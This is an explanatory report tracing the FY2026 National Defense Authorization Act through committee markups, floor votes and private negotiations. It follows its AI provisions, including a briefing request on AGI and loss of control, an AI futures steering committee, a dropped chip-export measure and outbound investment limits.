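# How the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law, and what happened to its AI provisions

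## What the annual defense bill is and how it is made

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs and a few smaller defense activities. It deals mainly with ships, aircraft, military pay, construction and purchasing. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write it. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026, which the Senate committee counts as the 65th annual NDAA, on 18 December 2025. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act.

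### Authorizing money and providing it

An authorization creates or continues a program, lays down rules for it and names a sum that Congress may later provide. Only an appropriation, which is a separate law, gives a department the power to commit money. The 2026 NDAA authorized $890.6 billion for national defense, $8.0 billion more than the president had requested, according to a funding summary from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). (The Senate committee's summary has $900.6 billion. House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) explain in a note that the lower figure leaves out authorizations beyond their committee's jurisdiction.)

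Congress passed the department's main appropriation, $839.2 billion, after the NDAA, on 3 February 2026, following two lapses in funding. Between the lapses, a stopgap law held the department to roughly the previous year's levels and barred it from spending fiscal 2026 funds on new research programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). A research program that the NDAA first authorized in December therefore had to wait for the appropriation. Much of the act's AI text consists of orders to officials, which do not depend on new money in the same way. For example, the act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI but gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

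Before 1961, Congress could fund the military, except for construction, without first authorizing the spending. The Armed Services Committees changed this with a rider to the 1959 construction bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills* traces this history. The authorization requirement is now in title 10 of the U.S. Code.

### Why the bill carries other legislation

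In most other fields, Congress passes authorizations less regularly than it once did. Chuzi (2020) reports in *Defense Lawmaking* that Congress had passed no full State Department authorization since 2002 and no separate foreign aid authorization since 1985, and that for fiscal 2020 it appropriated $332 billion to programs whose authorizations had expired. Because Congress can fund what it has not authorized, the usual description of the NDAA as a "must-pass" bill is less convincing. The pressure to pass it comes partly from military authorities that lapse at the end of the fiscal year, and partly from Congress's unbroken record of passing the bill every year. Presidents have vetoed the bill for six fiscal years since 1979, but a defense authorization still became law for each of those years.

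Such a bill is very attractive to legislators whose proposals have no other route to passage. Thornberry (2021), who chaired the House committee from 2015 to 2019, describes the result in *The National Defense Authorization Act*. Members had used the NDAA to give federal employees paid parental leave and to stop a reorganization of the government's personnel office, and they had attached entire State Department and intelligence bills to it. House members filed 355 floor amendments to the fiscal 2016 bill and 752 to the fiscal 2021 bill. By December 2025, AI bills were also being proposed for inclusion, and a technology lobbyist called the NDAA "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

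A provision added to the bill may not make it into the final law. The House included a repeal of the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq in its fiscal 2020 bill, but negotiators removed it. Unrelated provisions can also reduce support for the bill. Thornberry attributes much of the Republican opposition to the House's fiscal 2021 version to measures on public lands in the West.

### Committee markup

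The yearly cycle starts with the president's budget request, which the Pentagon supplements with its own legislative proposals. After hearings, each committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend a draft bill and vote on sending it to their chamber. The chair and committee staff have the earliest say over the text because the first draft is the chair's, known as the chair's mark. In the House, a member whose amendment touches another committee's jurisdiction must bring a waiver from that committee, and a member who wants to add spending usually has to propose a cut elsewhere.

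House members submit some 300 to 400 amendments for the full committee's session, by Thornberry's figures. Staff work out the wording beforehand, and the committee accepts the great majority with little debate. Members argue over perhaps forty or fifty and take roll-call votes on about half of those. The session lasts twelve to twenty hours and is open to the public except when classified matters come up. It is less clear how much the public learns by watching. A former Republican staff member of the Senate committee told Chuzi that the House markup is "carefully stage-managed" to avoid votes with unknown outcomes. This source worked for the other chamber, but the description fits Thornberry's numbers, which also indicate that most of the bargaining is over before the public session begins.

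The Senate committee works mostly in closed session. In July 2025, only the personnel subcommittee, one of seven, held an open markup. The committee's report gives the results of roll-call votes, but outsiders cannot follow the debate that led to them.

Both committees publish a report alongside the bill. These reports contain directive report language, which is a set of instructions to an official to do something by a set date, typically to brief the committee or write a study. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's structure calls this language "not legally binding", though agencies generally treat it as a mandate and respond. Neither chamber considers or amends the report on the floor, and the president does not sign it, so report language never becomes statute. Several of the committees' 2025 AI items took this form, so their absence from the final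 act does not mean that anyone rejected them.

### Floor amendment

In the House, any member may file an amendment with the Rules Committee, which decides what the chamber may consider. In 2025, the filed amendments were numbered past 1,100. The committee publishes its recorded votes on disputed requests, so some refusals are easy to trace. For instance, the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838)* (2025) shows a 4–9 vote against allowing an amendment to withhold money from the Golden Dome missile defense project until the Pentagon passed an audit.

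The same resolution replaced the Armed Services Committee's text with a new one, Rules Committee Print 119-8, which the House treated as already adopted. Readers can find what changed at that point only by comparing the two versions. The resolution also let the Armed Services chair group amendments into en bloc packages, which the House adopts with a single vote. Each package got 40 minutes of debate, and no member could demand a separate vote on an item inside it. An AI amendment that enters the bill this way has an identifiable sponsor and a published text, but its level of support is unknown because members never voted on it alone.

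Senators have more freedom to offer amendments in principle than in practice, because the Senate usually arranges its debate by unanimous consent, which a single member can refuse. Ending debate over an objection normally takes 60 votes. Committee leaders therefore collect amendments that nobody opposes into a managers' package. One such package for the fiscal 2025 bill held 93 amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 Roger Wicker, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, offered a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill. The Senate changed it on the floor and then adopted it by unanimous consent.

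### Negotiating one text

The two chambers must pass the bill in identical words, and their versions always differ. Traditionally, each chamber formally appoints members to a conference committee to settle the differences. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2026) lists the rules. Committee meetings are open unless members vote to close them, which in the House takes a roll-call vote of the full chamber. A majority of each chamber's delegation must sign the result. The negotiators may settle only what is in dispute, within the range between the House and Senate positions, and may not add anything that neither chamber sent them.

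Informal negotiation has none of these requirements. Committee leaders and their staffs talk privately, agree on a text, and have one chamber pass it as an amendment to a bill the other has already passed. They can add something that appeared in neither version. They can also consult anyone, including party leaders and the White House, without leaving a public record.

A formal conference differs from informal negotiation more in openness than in limits on content. The House often waives objections to a conference report that exceeds those limits, and conferees have wide latitude anyway when the two chambers' texts are entirely different. But a conference at least meets, and in 2021 Thornberry described the NDAA conference as one of the few that still met in public. Congress then settled the bills for fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 without one.

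A public explanatory statement accompanies the compromise text and goes through it provision by provision. Under the heading "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", it lists what the House or the Senate had passed and the negotiators left out. This makes it the best single guide to what happened to an AI provision. However, the list does not cover proposals raised only in the private talks, because those were in neither bill.

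The compromise also needs a bill number, so negotiators often use a legislative vehicle, an existing bill whose text Congress replaces with the compromise. For fiscal 2026 they chose S. 1071, which the Senate had already passed. The House could then amend it and send it back, and Senate rules let senators vote on whether to take up a House amendment without debating that question first.

### Final votes and signature

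By this stage almost nobody can change the text. The House took up the 2026 compromise under a closed rule, which permits no amendments, two days after the committees released the text, which fills about 375 pages of the *Congressional Record*. The minority was allowed one procedural motion, to send the bill back to committee, which failed 209–216. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune moved to accept the House text and then added competing motions of his own, a common tactic that prevents other senators from proposing changes. The Senate voted 76–20 to limit debate and accepted the text unchanged. These votes are public, but each covers the whole bill, so a senator's yes vote is weak evidence of their view on any AI section.

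The president can sign or veto the bill but cannot remove individual provisions. His administration influences the bill earlier, through written objections to each chamber's version. The statement of objections to the House's fiscal 2021 bill was thirteen pages long and raised nearly sixty issues. In December 2025 the White House budget office stated strong support for the compromise version of the fiscal 2026 bill, and the president signed it 78 days into the fiscal year, compared with an average of 45 days since fiscal 1977.

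### The path of the fiscal 2026 act

The dates and votes below come from a second summary in the same series, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), which covers the bill's progress through Congress.

| Stage | Date | Bill number | Vote | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee markup | 9 July 2025 | S. 2296 (number assigned 15 July) | 26–1 | S.Rept. 119-39, 15 July |
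| House committee markup | 15 July 2025 | H.R. 3838 | 55–2 | H.Rept. 119-231, 19 August |
| House passage | 10 September 2025 | H.R. 3838 | 231–196 | H.Res. 682, the rule for debate |
| Senate passage | 9 October 2025 | S. 2296 | 77–20 | Substitute amendment 3748 |
| Release of compromise text | 8 December 2025 | House amendment to S. 1071 | None | Explanatory statement, *Congressional Record*, 10 December |
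| House vote on compromise | 10 December 2025 | S. 1071 | 312–112 | H.Res. 936, the rule for debate |
| Senate vote on compromise | 17 December 2025 | S. 1071 | 77–20 | Senate record vote 648 |
| Signature | 18 December 2025 | S. 1071 | None | Public Law 119-60 |

The Senate voted 77–20 twice on different texts, first in October on its own bill (record vote 570) and then in December on the compromise. A reference to "the 77–20 vote" needs a date, because a provision in the October text may be missing from the December one.

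The history of S. 1071 can also mislead. Bill trackers file all of it under the bill's final name, so Plural Policy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows the measure passing the Senate on 1 August 2025, more than two months before the Senate passed any defense bill. That day, without a recorded vote, senators approved a single section ordering the removal of Fernando V. Cota's remains from Fort Sam Houston National Cemetery in Texas. The *Congressional Record*'s *Requiring the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to Disinter the Remains* (2025) prints it in full. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025), the official record of the 11 December vote to take up the compromise, still gives the measure's title as a bill to disinter those remains, even though the compromise had replaced the original text.

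## The House bill: committee markup, floor passage and AI provisions

### From procurement bill to defense bill

H.R. 3838 began as a bill about Pentagon procurement. Its first part, the SPEED Act (Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery), aimed to shorten the time the department takes to develop and field equipment. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, dates the bill's introduction to 9 June 2025. The House Armed Services Committee then used it as the base for the annual defense bill, so the House version has both names in its title. The procurement changes had support in both parties, and in December the committee's Democrats still described them as the anchor of the final act.

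The committee released its subcommittees' drafts on 11 July and marked up the bill on 15 July, approving it 55–2 after nearly 14 hours. Only Ro Khanna and Sara Jacobs, both California Democrats, voted no, according to Roll Call's *Armed Services panel approves defense bill after marathon markup*. Members approved the seven subcommittee portions quickly and spent their time on other disputes. They voted 47–10 to allow more money for Ukraine's defense, and 29–28 to protect the work of the commission that had renamed bases honoring Confederate figures. An attempt to repeal the military health system's ban on abortions, which has exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life, failed 27–30. None of the disputes Roll Call describes was about AI.

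### Why the House vote was so much closer

Eight weeks later, on 10 September, the House passed the bill by only 231–196. Republicans voted 214–4 in favor and Democrats 192–17 against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, September 10th, 2025* (2025).

At least eight Armed Services Committee Democrats who voted for the bill in July did not vote for it on the floor in September, so the difference between the two votes can't be explained only by the possibility that the committee attracts members who like defense bills. Two Republicans joined the committee's Democrats to reach 29 votes on the base-renaming amendment, so the committee had 27 Democrats. Of these, 25 supported the bill in July, but only 17 Democrats in the entire House voted for it in September.

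The rule for floor debate, H.Res. 682, accounts for part of the change. The House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025) lists 298 amendments that members could offer. Democrats on the committee moved 14 times to add others and won once, when three Republicans helped them secure a vote on repealing the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq. The House later adopted that repeal 261–167. The committee refused amendments that included one requiring a governor's consent before certain National Guard deployments to a state and two on abortion. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for 9 September records that the House adopted the rule 210–207.

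Democrats objected to the lack of amendments on the Trump administration's use of the military, according to Bloomberg Law's *House's $892.6 Billion Defense Policy Bill Ends Iraq War Powers* (2025). Shane (2025), in *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal*, attributes the small number of Democratic votes to fights over social issues. The two explanations are compatible, since the rule blocked most of the amendments Democrats wanted but allowed Republican ones on transgender medical care and on who may use single-sex spaces at military installations. Social policy already in the bill seems a weaker explanation, because nearly all committee Democrats supported the bill even after losing the abortion vote in July.

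Before final passage, Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved to send the bill back to committee. The motion failed 208–219, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for 10 September. Every Republican who voted opposed it, along with one Democrat.

### How AI text entered in committee

The House Armed Services Committee's official list of its markup amendments, *H.R. 3838* (2025), labels each one either "Bill", meaning proposed law, or "DRL", meaning directive report language. Report language is far more common. It made up 45 of the 53 amendments in the first package from the subcommittee on tactical air and land forces. The committee agreed to that package by voice vote, so no tally exists for any amendment in it.

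Most of the AI proposals were in a similar package for the cyber subcommittee, the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025). Its cover pages are time-stamped 9:14 p.m. on 14 July, the night before the markup. Eight of the package's 44 amendments deal substantially with AI, and six of those eight are report language. They include requests for briefings on wider use of command software that relies on commercial AI, on connecting cloud providers to military networks, and on foreign-made optical parts in the department's AI data centers. The two dissenters, Khanna and Jacobs, opposed the bill even though the package included four of Khanna's amendments and two of Jacobs's.

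#### Ryan's briefing on artificial general intelligence

Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, offered the amendment with log number 4873. The package's summary calls it a briefing on integrating AI across the department, and that is accurate for much of the text. The amendment directs the Secretary of Defense to describe the department's tools for preparing data for large language models, give a timeline for deploying them, estimate savings and explain how the services review commercial products.

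The fifth item requested is an evaluation of the potential for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and of "any loss of control scenarios" and their risks to national security. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The seventh item is a set of recommendations on reducing the risks, research priorities and "potential regulatory frameworks" for AGI. The summary does not mention either item.

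The amendment set a deadline of 31 January 2026 for informing the House Armed Services Committee, but did not require a published report. Its opening line places it in the committee's report, House Report 119-231, not the bill, so it could not become law.

#### Jackson's AI institute

Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered bill text (log 5107) providing for a National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute at a US university that already does research sponsored by the department. The institute would bring together universities, companies and government laboratories to work on a basic scientific problem or a shared challenge in military AI. It could use federal money to manage data sets, give researchers access to computing power, and build testbeds where users evaluate AI systems before deploying them. The department would choose recipients by competitive review and fund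 them for five years, and could renew the funding once for up to five more. All recipients, including subgrant recipients, would have to be based in the United States.

The package's summary states that the amendment "establishes" an institute, but the text says only that the Secretary of Defense "may establish at least one". A secretary who never created an institute would therefore comply with the committee's wording. The text does not specify a sum of money. The provision reportedly became section 224 of the act.

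Comparing the two amendments shows why their legal form is a poor measure of how much they ask for. Jackson's was proposed law but left the decision to the secretary. Ryan's could not become law, yet it was written as an order with a date attached, and agencies usually follow such orders. Someone counting only statutory provisions would include the optional institute and miss the request about losing control of AI. (The package's other piece of AI bill text, from Jeff Crank of Colorado, was optional too. It allowed the secretary to create an advisory group on command networks, which could consider the role of AI.)

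#### Jacobs's survey of how AI models behave

According to the package's summary, Jacobs's log 5081 directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to survey the department's existing work on the "preferences, tendencies, and potential influence" of AI models in national security decisions. Such work might examine, for example, whether a model tends to recommend escalation when an official asks it for advice.

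The amendment printed under that number has a matching title, but its body is about the Joint Staff's use of AI decision aids in routine, non-lethal work. It includes a request for a report by 1 March 2026 on pilot programs, successful uses, training and risks. Identical text appears under Jacobs's other AI amendment, log 5273, where it fits the title. The most likely explanation is a copying error during revision, since log 5081 was on its fourth revision by then. Taken literally, the package contains two requests for the report on decision aids and none for the survey. The summary is therefore good evidence of what Jacobs wanted, but not of what the committee directed the department to do.

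### AI amendments on the House floor

Eight of the 298 amendments that the Rules Committee allowed had AI as a main subject. The House adopted five of them on 9 September, all as part of en bloc packages. It had not reached the other three when it stopped for the day.

| No. | Lead sponsor | What the amendment would do | Position at the end of 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | Cammack (Florida) | Give priority to partnerships with universities researching AI, hypersonics and biotechnology, and report on existing ones | Adopted, package 1 |
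| 149 | Himes (Connecticut) | Require yearly reports on the department's use of AI in its business practices | Adopted, package 3 |
| 206 | Moolenaar (Michigan) | Start an initiative to prepare for advanced AI and assess its security implications | Adopted, package 4 |
| 220 | Nunn (Iowa) | Analyze the tools available against adversaries' AI | Adopted, package 4 |
| 224 | Nunn (Iowa) | Plan up to $20 million of spending on advanced manufacturing, including AI-guided robotic forming, for hypersonic research | Adopted, package 4 |
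| 255 | Schweikert (Arizona) | Use AI in auditing the department's financial statements | Not yet considered |
| 256 | Schweikert (Arizona) | Allow AI in the weapon inventory system | Not yet considered |
| 267 | Self (Texas) | Encourage more AI pilot programs and require progress reports for five years | Not yet considered |

A ninth amendment, No. 192 from Morgan Luttrell of Texas, supported robotic process automation, which is software that carries out repetitive office tasks without a person present. The House adopted the amendment in package 4. Whether robotic process automation counts as AI depends on how AI is defined.

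These packages were large. The fourth had 64 amendments and 40 minutes of debate, which allowed less than 40 seconds for each amendment. The official summaries are also not always reliable. The 9 September issue of the Congressional Record describes Cammack's No. 81, an AI amendment that the House adopted, as providing "recommendations for alternative sourcing strategies". That phrase belongs to No. 80, which is about Chinese materials in munitions. As a result, a search of the digest for "artificial intelligence" would miss No. 81.

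Moolenaar's amendment, No. 206, was the broadest of the eight. Four Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. It directed the department to update its plans for adopting AI, assess what advanced AI would mean for defense, and analyze China's pursuit of advanced AI. This overlaps with the Senate bill's proposal for a committee on AGI, but the summary of the House amendment refers to "advanced artificial intelligence" and does not mention AGI or loss of control. The summary emphasizes making full use of the technology and competition with China.

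The other seven also promote AI, fund it or request information about it. Judging by their summaries, none would ban any use of AI by the department. This may help explain why they were easy to put into packages, since other members have little reason to object to an amendment that requests a report.

### The House's AI sections and the enacted law

The main text of the House-passed bill also had several AI provisions. Section 1531 dealt with a security framework for AI, and section 1512 with adding AI to cybersecurity training. Section 1532 provided for pilot programs using AI in vehicle maintenance, section 1533 for up to 12 generative AI tools, and section 1202 for a technology program with allies.

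The House bill's section numbers are not a reliable guide to the enacted law, because negotiators renumbered sections as they merged the two bills. Section 1531 of the House bill and section 1531 of the act, for example, may be unrelated. The final act has an AI subtitle, Subtitle D of Title XV, and puts other AI provisions elsewhere, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. To trace a provision from the bill to the act, readers have to match its subject and wording, with the help of the explanatory statement.

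Section 1061 of the act requires that Congress be notified of waivers from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops or fields them. None of the 298 floor amendments that the House Rules Committee allowed deals with such waivers, and neither does the cyber subcommittee's package of 44. The section could still have come from the House committee's own draft, another committee amendment, the Senate bill, or the private negotiations in the autumn.

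## The Senate bill: committee markup, floor passage and AI provisions

### Committee approval and the delay on the floor

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its AI provisions almost entirely in private, in markups on 8 and 9 July 2025 that ended with the 26–1 vote. The committee drafted S. 2296 as an "original bill" instead of amending one that a member had already introduced. Outsiders therefore had no earlier public version to compare it with, unlike with the House bill.

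The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, published that month, lists several AI items under "Cybersecurity". They include a team to assess the department's AI models, a task force on isolated computing environments for experimenting with AI, and a security framework for AI that the department buys. The committee also voted to add $32 billion to the president's request, and the final act kept $8.0 billion of that increase.

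The Senate voted 84–14 on 2 September to limit debate on taking up the bill, and 83–13 two days later to take it up. The bill then stalled for more than a month because senators who wanted votes on their own amendments objected to moving ahead, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal*.

On the morning of 9 October, Roger Wicker, the committee's chair, announced a deal on amendments. He warned that without a vote that day "a very small group of senators will have to write this bill" (Breaking Defense, *Senate passes $914B defense policy bill after resolving gridlock on amendments*). Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, then said she would oppose speeding up passage until Wicker agreed to a public hearing on National Guard deployments to cities. He did so within an hour, and the Senate passed the bill 77–20 that night.

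S. 2296 went no further than the House, which received it on 12 November and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee, according to Plural Policy. The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees still used its text in their negotiations. Wicker's warning proved partly right, because no conference committee met even though the Senate had passed its bill.

### How text entered without a separate vote

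Wicker had proposed his substitute amendment, No. 3748, on 4 September. The Congressional Research Service describes it as combining the committee's bill with additional provisions. Wicker and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, later modified it. On 9 October the Senate amended the substitute on the floor and adopted it by unanimous consent, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025). A senator's proposal could enter the bill in the first version of the substitute, in the modification, or as a floor amendment, but only a floor amendment has its own entry in the record of the day's votes.

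The deal provided for 17 stand-alone amendments and a package of 48 less controversial ones. The Congressional Record shows that senators adopted seven of the stand-alone amendments, all by voice vote, and rejected nine, including all eight that went to a recorded vote that day. (The seventeenth was probably a study of casualty assistance, which passed by unanimous consent.) Two of the eight, on the Federal Reserve's inspector general and on federal pay, won a majority but missed the 60 votes that the deal required. Senators agreed to drop that requirement for the seven that passed by voice vote.

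None of the Senate's recorded votes was on AI, so they don't measure support for any single AI provision. Only one of the 48 amendments in the package mentions AI in its official description. In it, Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a report on using AI in money-laundering investigations of terrorist groups and drug cartels.

The substitute added much more to S. 2296. Plural Policy's page lists the short titles of the separate acts inside the bill, and some match no amendment that the Senate adopted on 9 October. One of these is the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the yearly policy bill for the intelligence agencies. It is the most likely source of the enacted NDAA's four sections on AI in intelligence work. Sections 6601 to 6604 cover protecting AI from theft, sharing AI systems between agencies, testing them, and removing products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

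### What became of the committee's AI sections

Most of the AI sections in the committee's bill have a close counterpart in the act. The table takes the bill's section numbers from K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence Provisions In The Fiscal Year 2026 House And Senate National* (2025), a law firm's survey from before Senate passage, and pairs them by subject with the enacted sections that the Congressional Research Service and Kraus describe. A shared subject doesn't prove that an enacted section came from the committee's bill, particularly where the House had a similar provision. Readers can confirm each pair in the explanatory statement.

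| Subject | Senate committee bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI tools in military logistics exercises | 328 | Possibly 347, on AI in logistics |
| Cyber Command roadmap for work with industry on AI | 1602 | No clear match |
| Public-private cybersecurity partnership for advanced AI | 1621 | No clear match |
| Task force on AI sandboxes | 1622 | 1534 |
| Assessment and oversight of AI models | 1623 | 1533 |
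| Working group on shared data definitions | 1624 | 1504 |
| Steering committee on future AI | 1626 | 1535 |
| Cybersecurity and physical security requirements for AI | 1627 | 1513 |
| Ban on certain foreign AI | 1628 | 1532 |
| Standards for tracing the origin of digital content | 1629 | No clear match |
| Limits on AI research at the nuclear weapons agency | 3118 | No clear match |

Model assessment is one of the firmest matches. In July the committee described a "cross-functional team", drawn from different parts of the department, that would build a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. Section 1533 creates the same type of team with the same task. The sandbox provision also remained a task force to promote secure environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting working systems.

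Security requirements are harder to trace because the act has two sections on the subject. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems in use, and resembles section 1531 of the House bill. Section 1513 covers the physical and cyber security of AI systems the department buys. That fits the Senate committee's July description of its framework, so section 1513 is the better match for Senate section 1627.

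Accounts of the enacted ban on foreign AI differ. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1532 as prohibiting the department from using AI from DeepSeek and its funder, High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a narrower ban, on models from DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder. On Kraus's reading, the secretary of defense need only consider issuing guidance to restrict other companies based in adversary countries, so other Chinese developers might face no restriction.

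#### The sections without a clear match

Section 1629 of the Senate bill would have required the secretary of defense to develop standards for digital content provenance, the records attached to an image, video or other file that show where it came from and whether AI made it. Section 1621 would have created a partnership between the Defense Department and companies on the cybersecurity of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's section-by-section summary of the act's cyberspace title describes neither provision, and its numbering has no gaps within any subtitle.

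Negotiators therefore probably dropped both, at least as separate sections. They could instead have moved the text to another title or included part of it in a different section. Section 1513, for example, has the department work with industry and academia on its security framework, which is some of what a partnership would do. The evidence is weaker for section 3118, on the National Nuclear Security Administration, because the Congressional Research Service's overview covers that part of the bill only selectively.

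### The steering committee on artificial general intelligence

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services Committee, introduced S. 2604 on 31 July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The Armed Services Committee had already reported the defense bill, S. 2296, so S. 2604 may have restated a provision in that bill rather than been its source.

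The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defines AGI as AI systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. Kraus quotes the same wording from "an earlier version of the NDAA". That version was most likely the Senate's, because the summary of the closest House amendment, John Moolenaar's No. 206, mentions only "advanced artificial intelligence".

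S. 2604 put two people in charge of the committee: the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its members would include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. The bill gave them five tasks:

- analyze the models and supporting technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents and computer chips modeled on the brain
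- assess how far adversaries have progressed toward AGI
- analyze its military uses and implications
- write a strategy for adopting it, with ethical and policy limits, measurable goals and ways to pay for it
- study the threat from adversaries' use of AGI and develop ways to counter it

Section 1535 of the act keeps most of this design, including the co-chairs and the dates. The committee must be set up by 1 April 2026, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and end on 31 December 2027. But the act renames it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and broadens its mandate. The committee must now write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, including systems that, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also analyze how integrating such systems would affect military operations, and its strategy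 must include limits that keep appropriate decisions with people and prevent misuse.

These additions emphasize risk more than S. 2604 did, which treated AGI mainly as something for the United States to adopt and for its adversaries to misuse. The wider mandate also resembles Moolenaar's House amendment, so negotiators may have merged the two proposals, although similar language could have come from the department or committee staff.

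The act requires the committee to meet at least every three months, while S. 2604 set no minimum frequency. S. 2604 would also have required the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the final report. Basumallik and colleagues mention only the report's delivery to Congress in their account of section 1535.

#### The missing definition

The final law uses the term AGI without defining it, as Kraus points out. The committee can therefore choose its own threshold. If it reserved the term for a system that outperformed people at everything, it could report that AGI was remote and needed little preparation. The definition in S. 2604 would have made that harder, since it required only the potential to match people at most cognitive tasks.

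The omission matters less than it would have in the original bill, where all five tasks depended on the term. The enacted text also requires the committee to plan for advanced AI that falls short of AGI, so the committee must do the work even if the definition is disputed. But "advanced AI" has no obvious boundary either, and Congress will have trouble judging whether the report answers its question.

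As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon set up the committee by the 1 April deadline or whether the committee had met. The law does not require the department to announce either. In March, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee.

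### The GAIN AI Act

The Senate bill also contained a trade measure, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. According to MeriTalk's summary, it would have required US chipmakers to sell to American companies before selling abroad. Specifically, a company would have had to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. The measure had bipartisan support.

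The Senate-passed bill lists the act among its short titles, but none of the amendments that the Senate adopted on 9 October contained it, so it almost certainly came in with Wicker's substitute. Senators never voted on it separately, so the 77–20 vote can't be read as a vote for restricting chip exports.

The rule would seldom have blocked a sale unless exports were lengthening the wait for American buyers. Even without blocking sales, it could have been costly for chipmakers, because foreign customers could not have relied on delivery dates while American buyers had first claim.

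The administration's policy conflicted with the measure. On 8 December, as the compromise text came out, President Trump announced that the Commerce Department would let Nvidia ship its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the sales going to the United States. A rule on who gets chips first has little effect while exports to China are banned, so the measure would have mattered much more once the government allowed them.

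The compromise text left out the GAIN AI Act, MeriTalk reported. The president's decision on the H200 makes White House opposition a plausible reason, but it does not show who removed the act during the private negotiations or whether the White House's view was decisive.

### Limits on investment in Chinese technology

A different restriction on China did become law. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, offered it on 9 October as amendment No. 3926, one of the stand-alone amendments in the deal. The amendment provided for sanctions on certain Chinese persons, banned some US investments in China and required investors to notify the government of others. The Senate adopted it by voice vote. The short title "FIGHT China Act" in the Senate-passed bill appears to come from this amendment.

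The compromise text included investment limits under another name, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The enacted version restricts US investment in AI, semiconductors, high-performance computing and other sensitive technologies linked to "countries of concern". China is one of several such countries, but the official description of Cornyn's amendment mentions only China. Negotiators therefore appear to have extended the limits to more countries as well as renaming them.

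It is less certain whether the House bill had a counterpart. K&L Gates' survey of the House committee's AI provisions lists research with allies and rules for sharing technology, but nothing on private investment abroad. The Senate amendment is therefore the more likely origin, but the survey might have left out a general investment measure because it covers only AI provisions, and House members could have proposed their own text in the autumn talks.

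The COINS Act changed existing policy less than its length might suggest. In 2023, President Biden used emergency economic powers to order limits on investment in China, and the Treasury Department already banned some investments in AI and required notice of others. Its rules depended partly on the computing power used to train a system. The new law gives the Treasury clear congressional authority to run and revise that program. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, which Kraus calculates is about nine times the yearly amount the department requested in early 2024 to set the program up.

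This history may help explain why the investment limits survived and the chip measure did not. The COINS Act gave an existing program a firmer legal basis, while the GAIN AI Act would have added a condition to sales that the president was about to allow. When the compromise came out, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the investment limits "an important step" toward keeping the United States ahead in advanced technology.

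## The compromise text, the attempt to block state AI laws, and enactment

### Merging the two bills

After the Senate passed its bill, the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees spent about two months privately merging the House and Senate bills. In mid-November lawmakers expected to finish within days. On 2 December Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, still planned to release the text on Thursday 4 December. The committees announced their agreement on the evening of Sunday 7 December and published more than 3,000 pages that night, according to MeriTalk. The Congressional Research Service dates the text's release to 8 December, but the House committee's Democrats dated their summary of it 7 December.

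The House bill authorized $882.6 billion, the amount the president had requested, and the Senate bill authorized $914.3 billion. The negotiators settled on $890.6 billion, about a quarter of the way from the House figure to the Senate's.

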